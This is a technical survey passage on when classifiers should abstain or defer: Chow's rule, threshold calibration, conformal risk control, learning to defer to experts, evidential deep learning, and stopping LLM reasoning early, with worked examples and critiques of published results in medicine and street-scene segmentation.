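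*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows when Elkan's recommendation holds. If the model can represent the true probabilities, applying a cost-based threshold to its estimates is optimal given enough data. If it cannot, this is no longer optimal. The best model then depends on the ratio of the costs, and training should focus on getting the probabilities right near the cost-based threshold. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, found that deep networks also benefited from taking costs into account during training. Beta losses, a family of loss functions, led to lower misclassification costs than cross-entropy and also improved accuracy.

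These results give some support to training a prior head, since LeNet is an imperfect model on CIFAR-10, but they concern the loss used to train ordinary class probabilities, not a learned prior. All three of Sensoy and colleagues' methods use the costs only during training, then return the label with the highest pignistic probability.

When the costs of mistakes change, it is more convenient to keep them out of training. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model's confidence to decide whether to carry out an instruction, defer or refuse. The system estimates probabilities for four kinds of instruction, including clear, infeasible and unsafe ones, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The robot should refuse both infeasible and unsafe instructions, but carrying out an unsafe one has a higher loss. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot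 carries it out only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

An operator who changes these losses can recompute every decision from the stored probabilities without retraining. With EDL(p), the same change would require retraining the prior head, which is fairly quick because the rest of the network stays frozen. RiskEDL would require retraining the whole network.

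## When to abstain and how to set the threshold

Treating abstention as an extra action leads directly to a threshold. Let $c$ be its cost, such as the price of a second reading of a scan. The best label for an input $x$ has an expected cost of

$$r(x) = \min_i \sum_k m_k R_{ki}.$$

Answering has an expected loss of $r(x)$ and abstaining has a loss of $c$, so the classifier should abstain when $r(x) > c$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives this as the general form of Chow's rule. When the two losses are equal, both choices are equally good.

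Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of $c$. The expected loss of a label is then the probability that it is wrong, so the classifier should abstain when its top probability is below $1 - c$. If $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. With a top probability of 0.7, answering has an expected loss of 0.3, so abstaining is better. With 0.9, the expected loss is only 0.1, so the classifier should answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the top probability falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

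When one error is worse than the other, the range of probabilities in which abstaining is best shifts. In the earlier scan example, a missed cancer had a loss of 20 and a false alarm had a loss of 1. If the probability of cancer is $p$, the expected loss is $20p$ for the label "harmless" and $1 - p$ for "cancer". If a second reading has a loss of 0.5, abstaining has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 2.5% and 50%. A scan with a 10% chance of cancer should therefore go to a second reader, even though "harmless" is 90% likely to be right.

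For an evidential classifier, this rule, like the choice of label, uses only the mean of the Dirichlet. The Dirichlets (7, 3) and (70, 30) both have a top probability of 0.7, so at a threshold of 0.8 the classifier rejects both, although the second has ten times the total concentration. The amount of evidence still affects the mean through the flat prior. If all the evidence $e$ is for one class, the top probability is $(e+1)/(e+K)$, which reaches 0.8 at $e = 4K - 5$. That is 35 units of evidence with ten classes and 3,995 with 1,000 classes.

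### When the spread matters

The spread matters if the agent can learn something before it decides. In the earlier example of the two coins, a trial toss is worth nothing for the fair coin, but for the coin of unknown bias it cuts the chance of a wrong guess from 1/2 to 1/3, so it is worth up to a sixth of the loss from an error.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, build a rule on this difference. It uses the classifier's regret, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. If every error costs 1 and the Dirichlet is an accurate posterior, the expected regret is

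$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \pi_k\big] - \max_k m_k.$$

For the fair coin, both terms are 1/2 and the regret is zero. For the unknown coin, the first term is 3/4, so the regret is 1/4. A rule that abstains when regret exceeds 0.1 would answer for the fair coin and abstain for the unknown one. This makes sense if abstaining means collecting more data, because more data cannot make a fair coin predictable. But the rule is poor for avoiding errors, because it accepts guesses that are wrong half the time.

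Franc and Paplham tested the rule by fitting cubic curves to simulated data. Rejecting by regret left the least regret among the accepted predictions at every training-set size. With little data, rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well, because ignorance made up most of the total. These simulations used exact Bayesian posteriors, which EDL does not provide.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, connect the two rules. Let $A$ be the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur on an input, and $E$ the regret. For a system that must keep both its selective risk and its average regret within limits, they prove that the best rule is a threshold on

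$$(1 - w)A + wE, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le w \le 1.$$

At $w = 1/2$ this ranks inputs by their total expected loss, as Chow's rule does, and at $w = 1$ it ranks them by regret alone. The theorem uses the true values of $A$ and $E$, but an evidential network has to estimate them. The network's spread depends heavily on the weight of the training penalty, so a rule based on regret introduces a source of error that Chow's rule avoids.

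### Ambiguous inputs and novel inputs

Unfamiliar inputs give another reason to look beyond the mean. Chow's rule is optimal if the class probabilities are right, but the training data offers little support for them when an input is unlike anything in it. Such an input calls for novelty rejection, not the ambiguity rejection that Chow's rule provides. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, cite a medical system that makes no predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on. The two kinds of rejection call for different scores:

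| Reason to reject | Scores from a Dirichlet | Scores from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Expected cost of the best label, top mean probability, entropy of the mean | Top softmax probability |
| Novelty | Vacuity, mutual information | Density of the input, distance to the nearest typical example, reconstruction error of an autoencoder |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. Paplhám and colleagues note that the ideal novelty score is the input's density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. This ratio does not depend on the classifier's errors, so even a perfect novelty detector may reject inputs that the classifier would label correctly.

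In an evidential classifier, high vacuity limits the top probability. The mean probability of a class is its belief plus $u/K$, where $u$ is the vacuity and $K$ is the number of classes, so the top probability cannot exceed $1 - u(K-1)/K$. With ten classes and a probability threshold of 0.8, Chow's rule already rejects every input whose vacuity is above 0.22. A separate vacuity check changes decisions only if its limit is below 0.22.

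A vacuity check cannot replace Chow's rule, however. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes an evidential classifier that uses total concentration as its confidence measure. In the earlier car example, the evidence of (50, 0, 40) would easily pass such a check, although the top probability is only 0.55. A system that may receive both ambiguous and novel inputs needs both checks. Even together, they miss an unfamiliar input that receives plenty of evidence for a single class.

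### Setting the threshold on held-out data

An operator may know the cost of abstaining, or may instead have a limit on the error rate or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule is optimal in all three cases. The classifier ranks inputs by the expected cost of their best label and answers those below a threshold, and only the value of the threshold differs. In practice, the operator can set it as follows:

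1. Train the classifier, choose the score and change neither afterward.
2. Compute the score for labeled examples that played no part in training or model selection.
3. Sort these examples by score and work out the coverage, error rate and total cost at each possible threshold.
4. Pick the threshold with the lowest total cost, the highest coverage within the error limit, or the lowest error rate at the required coverage.
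5. Measure the result on further examples that played no part in step 4.

For 90% coverage, the operator can set the threshold at the 10th percentile of the confidence scores, which requires no labels. If the loss from abstaining is known, the operator can use labels to correct for miscalibrated probabilities. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.2, and 100 of the held-out images have top probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9. If the classifier gets 25 of them wrong, answering them gives a loss of 25 and abstaining gives a loss of 20, so the threshold should be 0.9 instead of 0.8. The operator needs to set a vacuity threshold separately for each trained network, because the activation function, the KL weight and the number of classes all affect the scale of vacuity.

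Changing the confidence threshold does not correct errors in how a classifier ranks its predictions. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted predictions if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the scores above it taken together. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, lists five reasons why classifiers fall short of the ideal trade-off between accuracy and coverage: ranking errors, randomness in the labels, the limits of the model, small samples, and a mixed group that includes distribution shift. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not correct the ranking errors.

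### What an error guarantee covers

The error rate on held-out data is an estimate, but a large enough sample can support a guarantee. Suppose a classifier answers 299 held-out examples above a preset threshold and gets them all right. If its true error rate above that threshold were more than 1%, it would get all 299 right less than 5% of the time, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. An operator who tries ten thresholds and keeps the best one needs to correct for the search. Dividing the 5% by ten raises the required number of error-free examples from 299 to 528.

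Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought this kind of guarantee to deep networks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes their method as rejecting enough inputs to keep the selective risk below a chosen level with high probability. The guarantee covers the average over accepted inputs, so the error rate for a particular group of inputs can be much higher.

Conformal risk control offers a different guarantee. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or no answer. With $m$ held-out examples, the method chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies

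$$\frac{1 + \text{number of wrong answers}}{m + 1} \le \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is the limit. The added 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next input. With 999 examples and a limit of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers, and the probability of a wrong answer on the next input is then at most 2%.

This limit is on wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. If the classifier answers only half of the inputs, wrong answers on 2% of all inputs give a selective risk of 4%. Conformal risk control does not directly limit selective risk, which can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. A related method, Learn then Test, can handle such risks by treating the choice of threshold as a set of statistical tests. The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples, so an unlucky sample can leave the system above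 its limit.

Both kinds of guarantee require new inputs to come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose 95% of the held-out images show clear weather, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% show fog, with an error rate of 20%. The overall rate is 1.95%, just within a 2% limit. On a day when half the images show fog, the same classifier and threshold have an error rate of 10.5%.

Training on foggy images does not solve this if the held-out set is still mostly clear. According to *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, the calibration inputs must have the same kind of corruption as future inputs. If there are several known conditions, an operator can calibrate on each separately and use the most cautious setting. This preserves the conformal guarantee in each of those conditions, because extra caution never raises the loss, but the classifier abstains more often. The guarantee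 does not cover unanticipated conditions.

Some uncertainty scores work better than others when data changes over time. Doku tested recommendations on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. When uncertainty came from missing data, such as a new user's short history, accuracy rose almost steadily as the threshold became stricter. When the test ratings came from a later period, tightening the threshold on a score that counted past observations lowered accuracy three times, as often as abstaining at random did. Ensemble disagreement and a measure of how recent the data was reduced this to one or two drops. Evidence in EDL is also a kind of count, so it may have the same weakness when many old examples support a pattern that no longer holds.

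### Whether a Dirichlet helps on familiar inputs

Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, compare EDL's averaged loss with the plug-in loss at the Dirichlet mean. For a smooth loss $\ell$, they expand the average around the mean $\mathbf{m}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\boldsymbol{\pi}, y)] = \ell(\mathbf{m}, y) + \frac{1}{2(\alpha_0 + 1)} \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(H\big(\mathrm{Diag}(\mathbf{m}) - \mathbf{m}\mathbf{m}^{\top}\big)\Big) + \text{remainder}.$$

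$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the mean. There is no first-order term because deviations from the mean average to zero. The second-order term multiplies $H$ by the covariance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as evidence grows. If the second derivatives are bounded and do not change too abruptly, the gap between the two losses is at most a constant divided by $\alpha_0 + 1$. For squared error, the second-order term is exactly EDL's variance term and the remainder is zero.

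Cross-entropy needs separate treatment because its curvature grows without bound as the correct class's probability approaches zero. Hayta and colleagues bound the gap between the averaged and plug-in losses by $1/\alpha_0 + 1/\alpha_y$. For the Dirichlet (8, 2, 1), these losses are 0.336 and 0.318 if class 1 is correct, but 2.93 and 2.40 if class 3 is correct. The approximation is therefore poor when the correct class has little evidence, which is often when abstention matters most. Even when two losses have similar values, training on them can produce networks that assign different amounts of evidence.

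The ordinary softmax classifier is a special case whose output is the mean of a Dirichlet with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ and no added prior, so standard cross-entropy is a plug-in loss. This purely formal equivalence does not make $\alpha_0$ a meaningful amount of evidence.

They then trained nine versions of a small speech network to recognize 30 spoken commands, training each version five times. The network abstained when either the entropy of its mean probabilities or its vacuity was too high. The table gives the percentage of all test recordings that each version answered correctly, first without abstention and then with thresholds at which 99% or 99.9% of its answers were correct. For versions without a prior, the researchers added 1 to each class's evidence before computing vacuity.

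| Version | No abstention | Entropy, 99% | Vacuity, 99% | Entropy, 99.9% | Vacuity, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with KL term | 96.8 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Softmax with averaged loss | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 50.8 |
| Softplus without prior | 97.1 | 96.1 | 63.9 | 87.6 | 52.9 |
| EDL, cross-entropy | 96.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
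| EDL, cross-entropy without KL term | 96.7 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Plug-in EDL, cross-entropy | 96.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| EDL, squared error | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Plug-in EDL, squared error | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The ordinary softmax network with an entropy threshold did best at both levels shown. It beat EDL with cross-entropy by 0.7 points at the 99% level and 6.8 points at the 99.9% level. The 6.8-point lead is less certain because only one answer in 1,000 may be wrong at that level, so a few recordings can move the threshold a long way. Hayta and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test recordings, so all the results are probably somewhat better than a deployed system would achieve.

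Vacuity was useful mainly in networks trained with the KL term. Adding this term to the softmax network raised its vacuity result at the 99.9% level from 62.0 to 80.4, but lowered its entropy result from 88.4 to 84.5. Averaging the loss over the Dirichlet without a KL term did not make vacuity competitive. In the standard EDL networks, vacuity and entropy gave nearly identical results. One would expect this if almost all the evidence is for one class, because both scores then depend only on the amount of evidence.

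The plug-in EDL results are harder to explain. The listed settings include no KL term for these versions, so with cross-entropy they should resemble EDL without that term. Their vacuity result at the 99.9% level is 83.6, close to EDL with the term and far above the 47.1 for EDL without it. The approximation theorem does not explain this difference.

The study gives no reason to prefer a Dirichlet to a softmax output for abstaining on familiar inputs. This is consistent with Chow's rule and the earlier ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues. The speech tests included no unfamiliar sounds, so they don't show whether a Dirichlet helps with unfamiliar inputs.

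### Returning several labels or none

A classifier that is too uncertain to predict a single label may still be able to rule out most labels. Credal deep evidential classification (CDEC), from *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, trains several PostNet models with different activation functions. The models' probability vectors and all mixtures of them form a credal set. CDEC returns the smallest set of labels whose total probability reaches a chosen level under every vector in the credal set.

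In one example, three models give the first two labels combined probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80. Adding a third label raises these totals to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95. If the required level is 0.9, the system returns all three labels, although the first model alone would return only two.

CDEC abstains when its total uncertainty, the highest entropy in the credal set, is close to the maximum possible. It treats the lowest entropy in the set as aleatoric uncertainty and the difference between the two as epistemic. With two classes, if every model gives each class a probability of 0.5, both entropies are 1 bit and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives the first class 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, an equal mixture of them still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the lowest entropy is 0.29 bits, so epistemic uncertainty dominates. The system uses quick bounds on the highest entropy,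 and when these are too loose to determine which kind of uncertainty dominates, it abstains without classifying the uncertainty.

On MNIST digits, CDEC with three models was 98.11% accurate, compared with 97.27% for a single PostNet. With the required level at 95%, its answers contained 1.34 labels on average and included the correct one for 99.82% of images. Averaging the same three models' probabilities gave the same accuracy and shorter answers, which contained 1.21 labels on average and included the correct one for 99.74% of images. Keeping the whole credal set therefore added little on this easy task. CDEC's epistemic score was also slightly worse at detecting errors than disagreement among three softmax networks (0.947 against 0.957, where 0.5 is chance).

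CDEC answered 95.6% of the images and its error rate fell from 1.89% to about 0.79%, but most of the abstentions occurred because it used a quick, loose upper bound on total uncertainty. The bound adds $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, to the highest entropy among the three models. With the limit at 90% of the maximum for ten classes, CDEC in effect answered only when every model's entropy was at most 1.40 bits. When the researchers computed total uncertainty accurately, it answered 99.96% of the images. An entropy limit on each model would have produced the same useful abstentions without a credal set.

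The interval version, IDEC, needs only one network when making predictions. Its credal set contains every distribution obtained by multiplying each class probability by a factor between 1 and $1 + d$, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If a set of labels has a probability of 0.98 and $d = 1.58$, its lowest probability within the credal set is 0.95. Conformal risk control was used to choose $d$, limiting how far IDEC could underestimate the worst-case expected loss according to CDEC. On the test images, the average discrepancy was 0.0233, slightly above the limit of 0.02. The guarantee averages over calibration samples, so a single sample can exceed the limit. IDEC answered 96.4% of the images, and its error rate fell from 2.73% to 1.39%. A stricter method reduced the discrepancy to 0.0140 but increased the average answer from 2.13 labels to 3.22.

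When random noise was added to the digits, CDEC's accuracy fell to 47.9%, while a Bayesian method with similar networks stayed at 90.3%. Calibration on clean images did not protect against the noisy inputs, but a novelty check could have caught many of them, because CDEC's uncertainty scores still separated noisy images from clean ones well.

### Training a classifier to abstain

Some classifiers learn during training when to abstain. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has one output for the label and another for whether to answer. Training minimizes the selective risk and penalizes coverage below a target. Errors on rejected inputs carry little weight in the loss, so the network can specialize in the inputs it will answer. Changing the coverage target requires retraining.

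Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, adds an output for abstention and treats the output probabilities as bets. A bet on the correct class pays $o$ times the stake, while the share $p_0$ placed on abstention is returned unchanged. The loss is

$$-\log(o\,p_y + p_0).$$

A network given the true class probabilities would minimize its expected loss by assigning all its output probability to abstention whenever no class probability exceeded $1/o$. With $o = 1.25$, this limit is 0.8, the same as Chow's threshold when the loss for abstaining is 0.2.

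Franc and colleagues' theorem shows that, for any fixed classifier, no abstention rule can beat a threshold on the true expected loss of its predictions. Training can therefore help only by improving the estimate of this loss or the classifier itself. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2023) attributed the gains of methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers to better classifiers. Applying a threshold to the same networks' class scores, instead of using their learned abstention outputs, improved the results.

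Other methods improve the ranking without changing the classifier. Franc and colleagues train a separate score to predict which of a trained classifier's answers will have the highest losses. In their tests, this score consistently beat common baselines. Rabanser saves copies of the network during ordinary training and rejects inputs on which these copies disagree. An operator could add either score to an evidential network and compare it with entropy and vacuity on the same held-out data.

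## Handing the decision to a person or a fallback

An abstention threshold assumes one fixed penalty for not answering. When a classifier defers, someone else decides, so the penalty depends on how likely they are to be right about this input, what it costs to ask them, and whether they can respond in time. For example, a radiologist who is good at spotting fractures but often misses early tumors is a better fallback for a doubtful fracture than for a doubtful tumor.

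Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write this as a loss for the whole system. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's label and $m$ the expert's decision, and let $r(x)$ be 1 when the system defers and 0 when it answers. The loss is

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x, y, h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \ell_{\text{exp}}(x, y, m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big],$$

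where $\ell$ is the cost of the classifier's answer and $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ is the cost of the expert's, including any fee for asking. If $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ is a constant, this becomes the abstention problem that Chow's rule solves. If every error has a loss of 1 and asking costs $c(x)$, the best rule is to defer when

$$\max_k \eta_k(x) \le q(x) - c(x),$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $q(x)$ is the probability that the expert is right about $x$.

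### When an uncertain model should still answer

Experts can be wrong surprisingly often. Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment*, cite a study of nine radiologists reading chest X-rays. On average, they found only 50% of the abnormalities but read more than 95% of the normal images correctly.

Suppose a classifier with accurate probabilities examines two scans, and the radiologist on duty finds 50% of abnormalities and clears 95% of normal scans.

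| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an abnormality | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model's label | Abnormal | Normal |
| Chance the model is right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance the radiologist is right | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815 |
| Better choice if asking is free | Answer | Defer |

With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system would refer both scans, and referring scan A would make an error more likely. No uncertainty score from the classifier can prevent this mistake. For example, an evidential network might output (7, 3) for scan A and (3, 7) for scan B, and both outputs have the same vacuity, entropy and mutual information.

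The decision can change again when some mistakes are worse than others. If a missed abnormality has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, labeling scan B "abnormal" has an expected loss of 0.7. The radiologist's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.79, so the model should now answer on both scans. This calculation assumes the radiologist is equally accurate on all abnormal scans, and equally accurate on all normal ones. In practice, subtle abnormalities are easier to miss, so $q$ has to depend on the input.

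### Training a system to defer

The system loss jumps whenever the system switches between answering and deferring, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions. They add one output for deferral, $\perp$, and apply softmax to all $K+1$ outputs. For an example with label $y$ and expert decision $m$, the loss is

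$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, which is ordinary cross-entropy. If the expert was right, the network can also lower its loss by putting probability on deferral. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the outputs approach

$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+q}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The denominators are equal, so the deferral output is largest when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label. For scan A, the outputs are 0.43 for "abnormal", 0.18 for "normal" and 0.39 for deferral, so the system answers. For scan B, they are 0.17, 0.39 and 0.45, so it defers.

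A simpler method is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two models' confidence. This suits an existing evidential classifier because it leaves the Dirichlet unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail when the classifier is limited. Suppose the classifier can draw only a straight boundary between two classes, and the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and may classify neither well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the expert can handle the larger group and the classifier can fit the smaller one.

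Later work gives stronger guarantees for models restricted to a chosen family. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) introduced a surrogate loss that finds an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule if the family contains one. According to *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the 2020 loss lacks this property, and the 2023 paper left open whether its own loss also leads to the best decisions when the models are unrestricted. The 2024 paper develops losses with both properties. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to choosing among several experts.

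These methods learn from a record of the expert's decisions, which many datasets don't have. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for their chest X-ray tests. Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem, because the training data is as poor a guide to the expert's accuracy on them as to their labels. High vacuity could be a reason to send such inputs to a designated person, provided the network does produce little evidence for them.

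### When waiting is an option

The robot in CATWAY, which can carry out an instruction, defer or refuse, compares the expected losses of a single decision. An agent acting over time can also slow down and take another look. Let $J(s)$ be its lowest achievable expected cost given what it knows, $s$. Then

$$J(s) = \min\big\{\, r(s),\; d(s),\; f(s),\; c + \mathbb{E}[J(s')] \,\big\},$$

where $r$ is the expected cost of acting on the best label, $d$ of asking for help, $f$ of taking a safe action, and $c$ of waiting for an observation that changes its knowledge to $s'$.

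Suppose a car's camera sees a shape that has a 10% chance of being a pedestrian. Driving on would incur a loss of 100 if it is one, so the expected loss is 10. Braking hard incurs a loss of 2, because the car behind may hit it. Slowing down for a better view incurs a loss of 0.3. If the better view shows for certain whether the shape is a pedestrian, the car will need to brake only 10% of the time, and the total expected loss is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Slowing down is therefore the best choice, unless the shape is so close that the delay raises the loss from slowing down from 0.3 to more than 1.8. A remote operator might recognize the shape more reliably than the camera, but would be no help if the reply took ten seconds.

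If fog would make the next image just as unclear, slowing down for another look would raise the loss for braking from 2 to 2.3. The agent needs to estimate whether another observation will reduce its uncertainty, and its confidence may be a poor guide. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When Ortiz reduced the number of frames from as many as 18 to six, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. An agent that requested more frames only when its confidence was low would often have continued without them.

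A confidence threshold still controlled errors when frames were missing, although the confidence scores did not reveal how much information was missing. With all the frames, the threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% while the system answered 63.7% of questions. With six frames, the same threshold gave an error rate of about 9%, and coverage fell to 53.7%. These error rates support a milder conclusion than Ortiz's claim that confidence thresholds become unreliable when evidence is missing.

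The kind of uncertainty could in principle indicate which fallback to use. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of methods for signals recorded from the body, describes a proposal by van Gorp and colleagues in which a clinician would look again at recordings with high epistemic uncertainty, and recordings with high aleatoric uncertainty would be repeated. According to the review, current estimates do not separate the two well enough for this. The same limitation applies to EDL, because the spread of an evidential network's output depends so much on its training penalty.

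### Stopping a line of reasoning early

Language models that reason step by step can produce thousands of words before reaching a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* treats stopping as an action available at every token, or piece of a word. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Stopping earns a fixed reward $r_\perp$, which stands for the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. The value of continuing from a partial answer $y_{1:t}$ to a question $x$ is

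$$V_t = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_{1:t}),$$

and the system stops as soon as $V_t < r_\perp$. If the fallback is worth 0.5, the model keeps writing while it has at least an even chance of success.

The paper proves that if the values are exact, the rule earns at least as much on average as always finishing the answer, always using the fallback, or choosing between them from the question alone. The rule is not guaranteed to beat a system that decides at a fixed later point, because some answers recover after a bad start.

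For example, suppose $V_t$ is 0.4 and $r_\perp$ is 0.5. After another 100 tokens, the value will be 0.9 with probability 3/8 or 0.1 with probability 5/8. The rule stops immediately, for a reward of 0.5. Waiting for those tokens before choosing would give an average reward of 3/8 × 0.9 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is better if the penalty for the extra tokens is less than 0.15. The paper also proves that the rule is optimal if the underlying language model is optimal, but such a model would answer nearly every solvable question correctly, so a stopping rule would add little.

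The true value is unknown, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate it from the language model's internal activations at each token. The training target for every token was whether the finished answer was correct. They tested the rule on two small models from 2024, using school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench), and compared it with methods that decide before the model starts writing or at one fixed point.

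| Model and problems | Accuracy, always answering | Best alternative at 90% abstention | Stopping rule at 90% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, competition | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, competition | 43% | 75% | 91% |

These accuracies are for the 10% of problems that each system still answered. On the school problems, where both models started at 87% or 88%, the rule reached 92% with 10% abstention. It saved less computation than deciding from the question alone, keeping 63% to 86% of those savings at 10% abstention and 92% to 95% at 90% abstention. A value network trained on one set of problems also beat the alternatives on the other set.

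The accuracy results depend only on how the value network ranks partial answers, because the researchers set each threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate. An operator who wants to set $r_\perp$ to the fallback's real value also needs calibrated probabilities, and the researchers found that the network's calibration could be improved. They gave the fallback the same value for every question, so the rule models abstention rather than deferral to a human expert, who would be better at some of the abandoned problems than at others. They suggest letting $r_\perp$ vary with the question and the progress so far.

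### Evidential classifiers in medicine

Ghesu and colleagues applied EDL to chest X-rays a year after it was introduced. They used a screening collection of 185,421 images from 56,071 patients and tested the system on 565 images that two additional radiologists had read. When an image's vacuity was above a threshold, the system returned the message "Do not know for sure; process case manually." The table gives the average score for separating abnormal from normal images across five kinds of finding, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

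| Share of images rejected | Average score on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.93 |

A previous network scored 0.85 without rejecting any images. The study did not test that network with its least confident cases rejected, so the comparison does not show that vacuity is better than ordinary probabilities for choosing which images to reject. With two classes, a vacuity of 0.9 means the probability of an abnormality is between 0.45 and 0.55, so a rule that rejected probabilities near one half would have rejected the same images. *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (2020), an extended version of the study, reports the same kind of improvement on abdominal ultrasound images and brain scans.

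Later clinical studies report similar gains with various uncertainty methods. In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, a classifier was 92.4% accurate on all lesions. Its accuracy on the remaining lesions rose to 95.1% in a simulation that referred the most uncertain 10% to a dermatologist, and to 98.2% with 20% referred.

*Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* used Monte Carlo dropout instead of EDL. Its classifier correctly classified 79.3% of 2,303 images from 410 patients, and it rejected the 442 images (19.2%) with confidence below 0.8. The team chose that threshold after repeated experiments, which can make results look better than they would be on new patients. The rejection rate is also a poor measure of the work left for radiologists, because the rejected images could come from a small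 group of patients or nearly all of them.

### Evidential segmentation of street scenes

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so it can abstain on part of a scene. In *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained networks with the EDL loss on 171,098 street images from bicycle-mounted cameras in Lisbon. The labels were "path", "obstacle" and "background". Each label had separate thresholds for expected entropy and mutual information, and the system left a pixel unlabeled if either score exceeded its threshold.

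With a target error rate of 1%, the network DINOv2 accepted 97.6% of path pixels, with an error rate of 0.5%. It accepted 67.2% of obstacle pixels, with a reported error rate of 37.4%. Mask2Former's error rate on obstacles was 65%. SegFormer's was 0.6%, but its error rate on paths was 98%.

These numbers cannot all be right if they describe the same pixels. Before any rejection, 84% of the pixels that DINOv2 labeled as obstacles were correct, so 16% were wrong. An error rate of 37.4% on 67.2% of those pixels would mean at least 25% were wrong. The masks used as the correct answers are also imperfect, because automatic tools drew them and people checked only a subset.

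Even with reliable numbers, the procedure would not guarantee the target. It picks the highest threshold at which the error rate among accepted calibration pixels stays within the limit. This error rate is a selective risk, which ordinary conformal risk control does not cover, and the procedure makes no correction for sample size. It also sets the two thresholds separately but accepts only pixels that pass both, and these can have a higher error rate than the pixels that pass either one.

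The system leaves rejected pixels unlabeled, and the study did not test what a vehicle should do about them. Treating them all as obstacles would be cautious, but the consequences depend on where they are. If the 2.4% of path pixels that DINOv2 rejected lie along the edges of the path, the vehicle can keep driving, but a solid patch of the same size directly ahead would make it stop.

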